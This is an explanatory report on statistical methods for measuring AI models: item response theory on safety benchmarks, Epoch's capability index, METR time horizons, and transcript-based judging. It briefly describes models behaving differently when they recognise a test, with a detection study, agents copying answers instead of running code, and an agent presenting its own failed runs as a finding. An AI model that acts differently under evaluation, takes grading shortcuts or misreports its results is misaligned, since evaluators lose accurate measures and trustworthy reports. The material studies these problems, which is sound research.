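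Random selection did as well as adaptive selection on HarmBench and much better on SafetyBench. The SafetyBench result may come from poor item estimates. Ten of the 29 models were held out, which left only 19 for fitting more than 11,000 items. With so few models, an adaptive test that picks the items with the highest estimated discrimination will often pick items whose estimates are high by chance. This can't be the full explanation, though, because adaptive selection worked on WMDP with the same number of models.

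Two other choices limit what these abilities mean. Spagliardi and colleagues reduced graded judgements to safe or unsafe, which discards severity. WMDP tests biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, so a wrong answer counts as safe, and a model with no biology knowledge would get a very high "safety ability".

### Whether safety is one ability

The 2PL assumes that a single number can describe a model. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues tested this in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (August 2026), using 192 models and eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. They fitted the 2PL to each benchmark separately, which gave each model eight ability estimates. For the 134 models with complete data, they then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities to explain the correlations between many measurements.

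One factor explained 47% of the variance in the abilities, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The researchers settled on three:

| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark; OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both reward refusing harmful requests, and models' estimated abilities on the two had a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Its correlations with the other two were between −0.77 and −0.67, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A developer can raise a model's scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench by making it refuse more requests of every kind, and an average over the suite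 partly hides the resulting drop on OR-Bench-Hard.

The evidence against a single factor is strong. The case for exactly three is weaker, since some of the statistical criteria preferred two. The third factor also has another possible explanation. AdvBench and Health-ORSC were the only two benchmarks in the suite that used text matching to grade replies, so what they share may be partly a grading method. The names are labels for patterns of correlation, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues themselves point out. (Do-Not-Answer, for example, is a test of refusing harmful requests, but it ended up under truthfulness.)

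In the same study, reversing OR-Bench-Hard before averaging made the average much easier to estimate. With 25 random items, the rank correlation with the full eight-benchmark average rose from 0.65 to 0.82, a bigger improvement than any of the item-selection methods achieved. But needless refusals raise the reversed average, and a model that refused everything would do well on the OR-Bench-Hard part. The reversed average is therefore a cleaner measure of strictness but a worse measure of what most users want. Reporting needless refusals separately from justified ones avoids having to choose between the two averages.

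### How far to trust the item estimates

School tests often have thousands of test-takers, while AI benchmarks usually have many more items than models. If every model above some ability passes an item and every model below it fails, the item's best-fitting discrimination is infinite. With few models, this happens by chance quite often.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the problem by dividing their models into two random halves and fitting each half separately. On average, the 25 items with the highest discriminations in the first half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the second half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. When the researchers added priors that discouraged extreme values, the figures rose to 68% and 76%. Anyone who fits the 2PL to a hundred or so models should use such priors too, and should still expect the best-looking items to lose about a quarter to a third of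 their apparent discrimination.

Statistical comparisons gave mixed support for the simpler version with equal discriminations. Likelihood-ratio tests, which check whether extra parameters improve the fit by more than chance would, rejected it on all eight benchmarks. It did better on seven of the eight under the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters more heavily. Both results make sense if items differ in discrimination but there are too few models to estimate each item's discrimination well. In that case, an ability ranking that disagrees with the pass rate is somewhat suspect, particularly if the disagreement depends on a handful of items.

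Takayama and Shimizu point out that querying the same models repeatedly reduces the noise in each model's results but adds no new test-takers. Related models add less information than the same number of unrelated ones, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In the safety study, 36 of the 192 models came from Alibaba's Qwen family.

Unstable estimates may also help explain why adaptive selection loses its advantage as tests get longer. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study, ten adaptive items estimated the full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. At 25 items, the advantage was 4% to 21%. At 50 items, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight benchmarks. An evaluator who can run a few hundred items per benchmark has little reason to use an adaptive test.

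### Results that don't fit the ability

The fitted 2PL also predicts which items a model of a given ability should pass. A person-fit statistic compares the model's actual passes and failures with that prediction. In human testing, someone who fails easy questions and passes hard ones may have cheated or stopped paying attention. In AI testing, the same pattern may mean that the model recognised some items as a test and behaved differently on them.

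Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on HarmBench by instructing models to be as cautious as possible during evaluation. When the instructions applied only to some items, person-fit caught more than 90% of the altered runs, at a 10% false-alarm rate. When they applied to every item, it caught only 35%, because a model that is more cautious throughout looks like an ordinary model with a higher ability. Comparing each model's ability with its own earlier estimate caught 84% of the runs altered on every item. None of the models had been trained to avoid detection, and models with such training would presumably be harder to catch.

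This statistic detects unexpected results on easy and hard items, so it can miss other problems. For model B in the earlier example, it would be exactly zero because all the items are equally difficult, even though B's failures are in the wrong places. The statistic also needs failures. Passing every item is consistent with any high ability, and two or three failures in 1,000 items provide very little evidence of whether a model's results are unexpected.

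## Placing models on a scale that spans many tests

A single benchmark gives precise ability estimates only for models whose ability is close to the difficulty of its items. When the best models score near the maximum, developers move to a harder benchmark, whose scores are on a different scale. If a model from 2023 scored 50% on an easy test and a model from 2026 scored 60% on a hard one, the percentages don't show how far apart the two models are.

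Two widely used scales compare models across many tests in different ways. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) connects benchmarks through the models tested on more than one of them. METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of each task by how long it takes a person.

### Linking an easy test to a hard one

The index treats a whole benchmark much as item response theory treats a single item. Each benchmark has a difficulty, the ability at which a model should score 50%, and a slope, which describes how quickly scores rise around that point. Suppose three models have these results:

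| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | not tested |
| Middle model | 90% | 20% |
| New model | not tested | 60% |

If both tests have a slope of 0.1, a model with success rate p is ln(p/(1−p))/0.1 points above a test's difficulty, or below it if the result is negative. The old model is at the easy test's difficulty. The middle model is 22 points above the easy test's difficulty and 14 points below the hard test's, so the hard test is 36 points harder. The new model is 4 points above the hard test's difficulty, which puts it about 40 points above the old model, although the two never took the same test.

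The comparison depends entirely on the middle model, and a model that scores near the ceiling links the two tests poorly. If the middle model had scored 91% on the easy test instead of 90%, the distance between the old and new models would grow by 1.2 points, whereas a change from 98% to 99% would add 7 points. Real data sets contain many overlapping results, so no single score matters this much, but the links still have to come from models for which neither test is trivial or impossible.

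Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, which covered about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. They dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, then chose the abilities, difficulties and slopes that minimised the squared prediction errors, with a mild penalty on extreme values. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

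The ranking broadly matched users' experience, for example by placing GPT-5 above o3. The abilities of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The calculation of abilities doesn't use release dates, so the researchers didn't build in the steady rise.

The method is weakest for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Few models do well on them, so most of their scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve. With a slope of 0.1, even scores as close as 1% and 2% imply difficulties 7 points apart. Ho and colleagues think they somewhat overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks. An overestimate may also make the first models that do well on a new test seem more capable than they are, until more results arrive.

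### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI turned this method into a public index, which used 41 benchmarks in June 2026. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

$$\mu_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

where C is the model's ability (Epoch calls it capability), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. Epoch AI calculates the index in four steps:

1. Keep a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including those near 0% or 100%.
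2. Replace scores below 0.1% or above 99.9% with those limits.
3. Estimate every ability, difficulty and slope together, along with the amount of noise in each benchmark.
4. Rescale the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

The third step is Bayesian. It starts from a very wide range of possible abilities and difficulties and draws thousands of complete sets of values that are compatible with the scores. A model's published score is its average ability across these draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

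The noise in a benchmark's scores has the standard deviation

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu_{m,b}(1-\mu_{m,b})}$$

where σ is the standard deviation at an expected score of 50%. Near the ceiling it shrinks more slowly than the gain from extra ability, just as the standard error of a pass rate does.

The two anchors set the scale's unit, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 placed 20 points apart. Neither anchor has an uncertainty interval, because Epoch fixed both scores by definition. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to these two.

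Published scores can change when new data arrive. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, an Epoch data insight by Lee, gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives it 166. This two-point difference is as large as the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 in Lee's comparison, so readers should only compare scores from the same edition of the index.

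### Why a wide range of difficulty helps

Epoch AI shows the effect of the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4). WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI has one of 0.21. The last two rows below extend Epoch's comparison to scores of 169 and 174. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from the previous record of 169.

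| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Expected score at ability 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
| Expected score at ability 174 | 91% | 99.8% |
| Ability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Between abilities 140 and 150, models' scores differ by 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 20 on WeirdML. Between 169 and 174, they differ by only half a percentage point on ARC-AGI and four on WeirdML.

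Noise in the scores also limits how precisely each test can place a model. If both benchmarks have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points at a score of 50%, then for a model with an ability near 145, the error is about 1 ability point from a single ARC-AGI score and 2.5 from a single WeirdML score. At 174, the errors are about 10 points for ARC-AGI and 4 for WeirdML. WeirdML is the more precise of the two above an ability of about 163, though even at 163 it is less precise than in the middle of its range. Neither test alone could reliably separate a model at 169 from one at 174.

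According to Ho and colleagues, the slope reflects how widely the difficulty of a benchmark's tasks is spread. Mixing easy, medium and very hard tasks produces a shallow slope and a test that takes longer to saturate, but fewer of the tasks are informative about any one model. A shallow slope isn't always a good sign, though, because scores may also rise slowly when the tasks depend on something other than general ability.

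The index has no maximum, but it still needs unsaturated benchmarks. Expected scores pass 90% on ARC-AGI at an ability of about 156 and on WeirdML at about 173, so neither result would normally help a model at 174 meet the four-score rule. Without harder tests, stronger models would eventually fail to qualify for the index, and those that did qualify would have very wide intervals.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

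An ability score of 174 has no meaning outside the index. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed a more familiar unit, time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

To find how long the tasks take, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where it has no reliable timings, an expert estimates the length. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve to each model's results:

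$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope. This is the logistic curve, where ability is the logarithm of h and difficulty is the logarithm of t. Epoch infers difficulty from the models' scores, while METR bases it on how long tasks take people.

The horizon for any other success rate p follows from the same curve:

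$$h_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For an 80% success rate, the term in brackets is 1/4. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and a slope of about 0.6, so its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes. A model that can do half of the 12-hour tasks may therefore be reliable only on much shorter ones.

The horizon measures a task's length by how long people take to do it, and AI agents usually finish much faster. An agent doesn't have an even chance of success on every task of that length. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people who are new to the task, and someone who already knows the project would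 often be faster.

### Where the time horizon runs out

METR's scale has no maximum either, but no task in the January 2026 version is longer than 30 hours. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, that version has 228 tasks, 31 of which take people at least eight hours. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

As models approached the end of the suite, their confidence intervals widened sharply. The first three rows below come from the January release, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post by a METR staff member (Cotra, 2026).

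| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Upper limit divided by lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |

For Opus 4.6, the upper limit is more than twice the length of the longest task. The model's fitted curve predicts a 37% success rate on 30-hour tasks, so the suite has no tasks long enough for it to fail nearly all of them. The data therefore only weakly constrain the curve for long tasks. Cotra describes the benchmark as nearly saturated.

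On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. A published horizon above 16 hours is evidence that a model can do very long tasks, but it doesn't show how much better the model is than another in the same range.

### How much the modelling choices matter

When a suite is nearly saturated, the estimate depends more on the assumed shape of the curve. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The changed results were strictly better than the real ones, yet its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

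The reason is that the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. A few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, which raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks, where few results contradict it. Removing these failures made the curve steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, as one would expect with fewer failures.

METR's analysis covers several other choices, mostly for recent models:

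| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, little change for most others | Lower for most recent models |
| Allowing for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0% to 60% | Perhaps 20% higher, but anywhere from 0% to 50% |
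| Treating all tasks over eight hours as eight-hour tasks | 10% to 15% lower | Less affected |

A curve with the same slope for every model predicted held-out tasks better than the other alternatives did. It gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about eight hours. Its better predictions are a good reason to prefer this lower figure, though both figures are well inside the confidence interval.

The drop on private tasks comes mainly from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. METR's suite includes five of them, all public, and Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on four. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. Opus 4.6 may just be unusually good at this kind of work, but a handful of tasks moved its horizon by almost five hours.

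Errors in the human times are harder to fix. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Some of the tasks listed as longest are probably shorter than their listed times, which inflates the horizons of the best models. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extended that trend back to zero noise. This lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours and 38 minutes, but that figure is very uncertain.

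Other corrections raise the estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A large systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate, so the trend is more trustworthy than the position of any one model. An error that grows with task length would distort the trend, though, and ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that better professionals had worked on the harder tasks, which could cause such an error. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated doubling time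 since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

A more basic problem is that doubling the time a task takes people may not always increase its difficulty by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results for 26 AI models and allowed the relationship between human time and difficulty to curve. It was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than 2-minute tasks.

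By this analysis, going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The refitted curves also predicted held-out results better than METR's did. How long a task takes people is still a good guide to its difficulty, but this needs rechecking whenever a suite adds longer tasks or new kinds of work.

### METR's newer tasks

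METR had already concluded in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it needed much longer tasks. It published results from a new suite on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The title continues with the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is far above the old suite's 16-hour limit, so the new tasks have restored some headroom. At that growth rate, though, horizons would grow from 16 hours to 40 in less than five months.

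The update also includes tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Human completion time alone can't capture the difference between coding tasks and judgement tasks, because either may take a person a week.

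### What one number hides

Both scales assume that a single number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't strictly true, but they made the assumption for simplicity. The number still works fairly well as a summary. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81% of the variation on average.

The researchers also used the models' estimated abilities to predict METR's time horizons. These abilities explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while individual benchmarks explained a median of 62%. This is good evidence that combining benchmarks removes noise. It is weaker evidence that there is only one kind of ability. Newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so two quite different skills would look closely related in a sample that runs from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The assumption of a single ability matters most when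 someone is choosing between models released in the same month, which span a much narrower range.

The prediction errors already showed some specialisation in 2025. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Lee found a reversal at the frontier with versions of the index for single domains:

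| | Overall index | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra leads by two points overall but trails by three in software engineering. A company choosing a coding model by the overall index alone would pick the wrong one.

The discrepancy is larger in Epoch's tests on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks the staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the output by the criteria they would use for an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In the October round of 11 tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

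In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer versions that roughly tied at the top of the index. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's work tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. If the tasks and grading were the same in both rounds, OpenAI's model gained about five points on the index without improving on the work tasks, while Anthropic's improved on both.

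With only 11 tasks, chance could explain some of the 17 points. The gap is statistically significant only if the standard deviation of the per-task difference between the models is below about 25 points, and it could easily be higher for such varied work. The graders also had one organisation's needs and house style in mind. The result gives Epoch a good reason to prefer Fable 5.2 for these tasks, but it is only modest evidence that the model is better at office work in general.

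None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, a finding that depends less on the gap between the two leaders. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Hong and colleagues describe a kind of mistake that rubric scores can understate, because an agent can earn many points for an experiment while getting the conclusion wrong. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on reply length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a discovery about the models it was testing.

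The work scores leave out some tasks that models can do. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Removing mastered tasks keeps the test useful for comparing models, but a score of 65% then understates how much of the original set of work a model can do.

### The cost of using several numbers

The simplest alternative to a single scale is a separate index for each domain, such as mathematics, software engineering or cybersecurity. Each index uses fewer benchmarks, so its estimates are noisier and it may run out of unsaturated tests sooner. Someone also has to decide which benchmarks belong to which domain. Separate indexes are still worth using when the choice of model depends on one kind of work and there are enough tests of it.

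A multidimensional model finds the dimensions from the data instead. With two abilities, the expected score might be

$$\mu_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_{b1}C_{m1}+\alpha_{b2}C_{m2}-d_b)}}$$

so that a benchmark can depend heavily on one ability and hardly at all on the other. The number of quantities to estimate grows quickly. For a data set the size of Ho and colleagues' in 2025, with 1,324 scores, the count would be:

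| Abilities per model | Quantities to estimate | Scores per quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 466 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 677 | 2.0 |

Many models have only a handful of results, often on similar benchmarks, and those results may provide almost no information about a second or third ability. The dimensions also have no natural names. A statistical model that uses "mathematics" and "coding" can predict exactly the same scores as one that uses their average and the difference between them. Researchers then have to choose an interpretation, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did when they named three factors in safety benchmarks. When each model leads on a different ability, researchers can rank the models only by deciding how much each ability should count.

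A simpler option is to publish the single ability along with the difference between each actual score and its prediction. At an ability of 150, a model should score 72% on ARC-AGI, so a score of 85% would reveal a strength that the index does not capture. This adds no parameters, but it works only on benchmarks where predicted scores are well below 100%. At an ability of 174, the prediction is 99.8%, so even a model that is exceptionally good at these puzzles could beat it by only 0.2 percentage points.

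## Comparing how models solve tasks they all pass

Two models that pass every item on a test get identical scores, even if one did better work or spent less money. A pass shows only that the result met the grader's criteria. It doesn't show how the model reached the result, how good the result was in ways the grader didn't check, or how much time and money the model used.

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined transcripts from CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark in which agents rerun the code behind published research papers and report a result. The best agents were by then passing nearly every task, but the transcripts showed that 20 of the 45 tasks allowed shortcuts, such as copying a number from an existing file instead of running the code. An agent that copied the number got the same mark as one that ran the code.

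### Predicting ability from correct answers

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether transcripts of correct answers can predict how well a model does on harder items. On a truly saturated benchmark there are no harder items to check the prediction against, so the researchers simulated saturation with models that had already been overtaken:

1. They grouped models by the half-year of their release. Models from one half-year served as references, and models from the next were the targets.
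2. They called an item saturated if the three strongest reference models all passed it.
3. They sampled up to 100 saturated items in each of four domains (science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity) and kept only the transcripts of correct answers.
4. They predicted each target's ability from these transcripts, using the references to calibrate the prediction.
5. They compared the prediction with the target's ability on the remaining, harder items, as estimated by item response theory.

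The main results cover 16 target models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026, all with visible reasoning. Every transcript shows a correct answer, so the score can't be used to tell which target is better. The baseline therefore assigns every target the average ability of the reference models.

The researchers compared four ways of using the transcripts. In pairwise judging, a language model reads two correct transcripts for the same item and judges which came from the more capable model. In absolute scoring, it reads one transcript and rates the model's capability from 1 to 10. The other two methods use a regression instead of a judge. One fits it to simple text features, such as length, number of tool calls and frequency of hedging words, and the other fits it to embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers.

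| Mean squared error | Baseline | Text features | Embeddings | Absolute scoring | Pairwise judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.70 | 1.69 | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 1.57 | 1.29 | 1.48 | 0.26 |
| All domains | 1.37 | 0.86 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging reduced the squared error by a factor of 5.3, which means the typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5 units of ability. Pairwise judging was the only method that significantly beat the baseline overall on the study's main test, which also penalises unstable predictions. Its gains in science and mathematics were not significant when each subject was considered separately.

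### From verdicts to an ability estimate

The judge is one of the three strongest reference models. It sees each pair of transcripts in both orders, in case it favours whichever comes first. If it prefers the target to a reference model in w of n verdicts, the log odds of a win are

$$\ell = \ln\frac{w+1}{n-w+1}$$

The judge also compares the reference models with one another. Their abilities are known, so these comparisons show how quickly the log odds rise with a real difference in ability. That slope, k, is the judge's sensitivity. A reference model of ability θ then gives the target an estimated ability of

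$$\hat\theta = \theta + \frac{\ell}{k}$$

Suppose the target wins 30 of 40 verdicts. The log odds are 1.04, so the target is about one unit above the reference if the judge's sensitivity is 1, and about two units above if it is 0.5. The final estimate averages over all references and benchmarks, with more weight on benchmarks where the judge was sensitive and consistent.

With eight references, eight targets and 100 items, pairwise judging takes up to 18,400 verdicts per domain. The researchers estimate that it costs $55 to $105 per half-year, compared with $2 to $7 for absolute scoring.

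### Newer models or better models?

The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes new models are no better on average than those from the previous half-year. A method can beat it by detecting that the new models have improved overall, without telling them apart.

The study's overall ability estimates allow a rough check of pairwise judging in coding. Average ability rose by 1.2 units from early to late 2025. Assuming the same rise again, and assigning the resulting ability to all eight early-2026 models, would have given a squared error of about 0.14. Pairwise judging was hardly better, with an error of 0.11. The late-2025 models ranged much more widely in ability, from −0.9 to 1.1. Assigning them all their true average would have given an error of about 0.62, compared with 0.17 for pairwise judging.

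The check is rough, because the study predicted abilities on harder items only, and those were probably more spread out. But it suggests that pairwise judging can separate models of the same generation when they differ widely. There is much less evidence that it can separate close rivals, which is what people usually want from a saturated benchmark. The researchers never had the judge compare two targets directly.

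Their definition of saturation was also lenient, since only the three strongest reference models had to pass an item. A stricter version required every reference and target model in the period to pass it. The table shows the error of pairwise judging as a multiple of the baseline's error.

| | Top three references pass | Every model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.33 | 1.18 |
| Mathematics | 0.32 | 0.81 |
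| Coding | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| All domains | 0.19 | 0.49 |

The method still works on coding and cybersecurity tasks that every model passes, but it loses most of its advantage in mathematics and all of it in science. The researchers note that science items often produce short transcripts, whereas two agents can work very differently on a long task that both complete.

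### Where the signal is, and what hides it

To find out which parts of a transcript the judge relied on, the researchers removed one kind of content at a time:

| Squared error of pairwise judging | Science | Mathematics | Coding | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Without reasoning | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Without tool use | no tools | no tools | 0.17 | 0.79 |

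Removing the model's ordinary messages made no significant difference in any domain, and neither did removing its reasoning in mathematics. The signal was also spread across the transcript. Removing the first, middle or last third usually did little harm, although in cybersecurity the last third mattered most.

Reasoning matters for these comparisons, but outside evaluators usually cannot see it because companies hide it in their commercial models. The researchers tested six commercial models on coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning hidden for all models. Pairwise judging beat the baseline on all six. The researchers did not repeat this test in cybersecurity or science, where hiding the reasoning also hurt results considerably.

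Judges also have preferences that can be mistaken for evidence of ability. In one example from the study, two models correctly answered a physics question. The judge preferred the stronger model in both orders because it had written out a derivation, while the weaker one had treated the result as well known. But the judge missed a mistake in the derivation, which gave the sum of two squares as 1 instead of 2. A developer could exploit this preference by training a model to write more derivations, which would raise its estimated ability without making it more capable.

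More items don't remove this kind of bias. In mathematics in early 2026, the error grew as the researchers added items. Replacing the judge with another strong reference model changed a task's squared error by a median of 0.30, more than the method's average error of 0.26. The researchers call the results robust to the choice of judge because the method's advantage over the baseline was larger than this change, but a change of that size could easily reverse the order of two similar models.

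### Failures in earlier periods

The researchers repeated the test in science and mathematics for each of five half-year periods, starting in early 2024. Pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten cases, including mathematics in early 2026, where its error was 0.57 and the baseline's was 0.41.

The method failed worst in early 2025, when the first reasoning models appeared among the targets. In mathematics, the squared error was 0.24 for the three targets without reasoning and 6.20 for the five reasoning models. The method underestimated the reasoning models' abilities by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Hiding the reasoning text from the judge reduced the error to 3.37, so the unfamiliar text explains at most part of the error.

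This failure is worrying because ability had just risen sharply, and an evaluator who relied on the method would have missed most of the rise. The method also needs recent references. For science models from early 2026, the squared error was 0.25 with references from the previous half-year and 10.39 with references from 2023.

### Cost, time and steps

Evaluators can compare cost, time and number of steps without a judge. On a corrected version of CORE-Bench, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 both passed 38 of 39 tasks, but Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. However, GPT-5.3-Codex ran at medium reasoning effort and GPT-5.4 ran at high. GPT-5.4 still passed 37 tasks at medium effort, so its users might save some of the difference by lowering its reasoning effort.

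A more recent example is GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on a broad index at roughly 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). List prices could explain the whole difference. Sol's price per token is a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's for new input and for output. For cached input, which the provider has already processed, it is a tenth, given the discount in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026). If both models used the same number of each type of token, Sol would cost between 10% and 20% as much. Buyers do save money, but the lower cost is not evidence that Sol needs less work to solve a task.

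A model can use fewer tokens than another and still cost more to run. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra matched GPT-5.6 Sol's index score with fewer tokens but cost more overall, because its prices were 2.5 times as high. Evaluators should therefore report both token use and cost.

Time is just as easy to misread. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on a computer-use test at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Being both faster and more accurate suggests a better model, but speed alone does not, because customers can pay for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that customers can pay double to make Claude Fable 5.2 run 2.5 times faster.

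The number of steps depends heavily on the software around the model. On one CORE-Bench task, GPT-5.4 passed in 35 messages with one set of tools and in 56 with another, where file permissions had blocked the original script. With a third set, it took eight messages but gave the wrong answer. Comparisons of cost, time or steps should cover only tasks that both models passed, because a model can keep all three low by giving up early.

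### Quality of the finished work

Graded quality is closer to what users care about, but it requires expert judgement. In METR's study of code changes, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had similar pass rates on the automated tests (60, 61 and 63 of 95 tasks). Maintainers reviewed the passing changes without knowing which model had written them. GPT-5's code was substantially lower in quality than the Claude models' code, and most of the improvement from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was in quality rather than pass rate.

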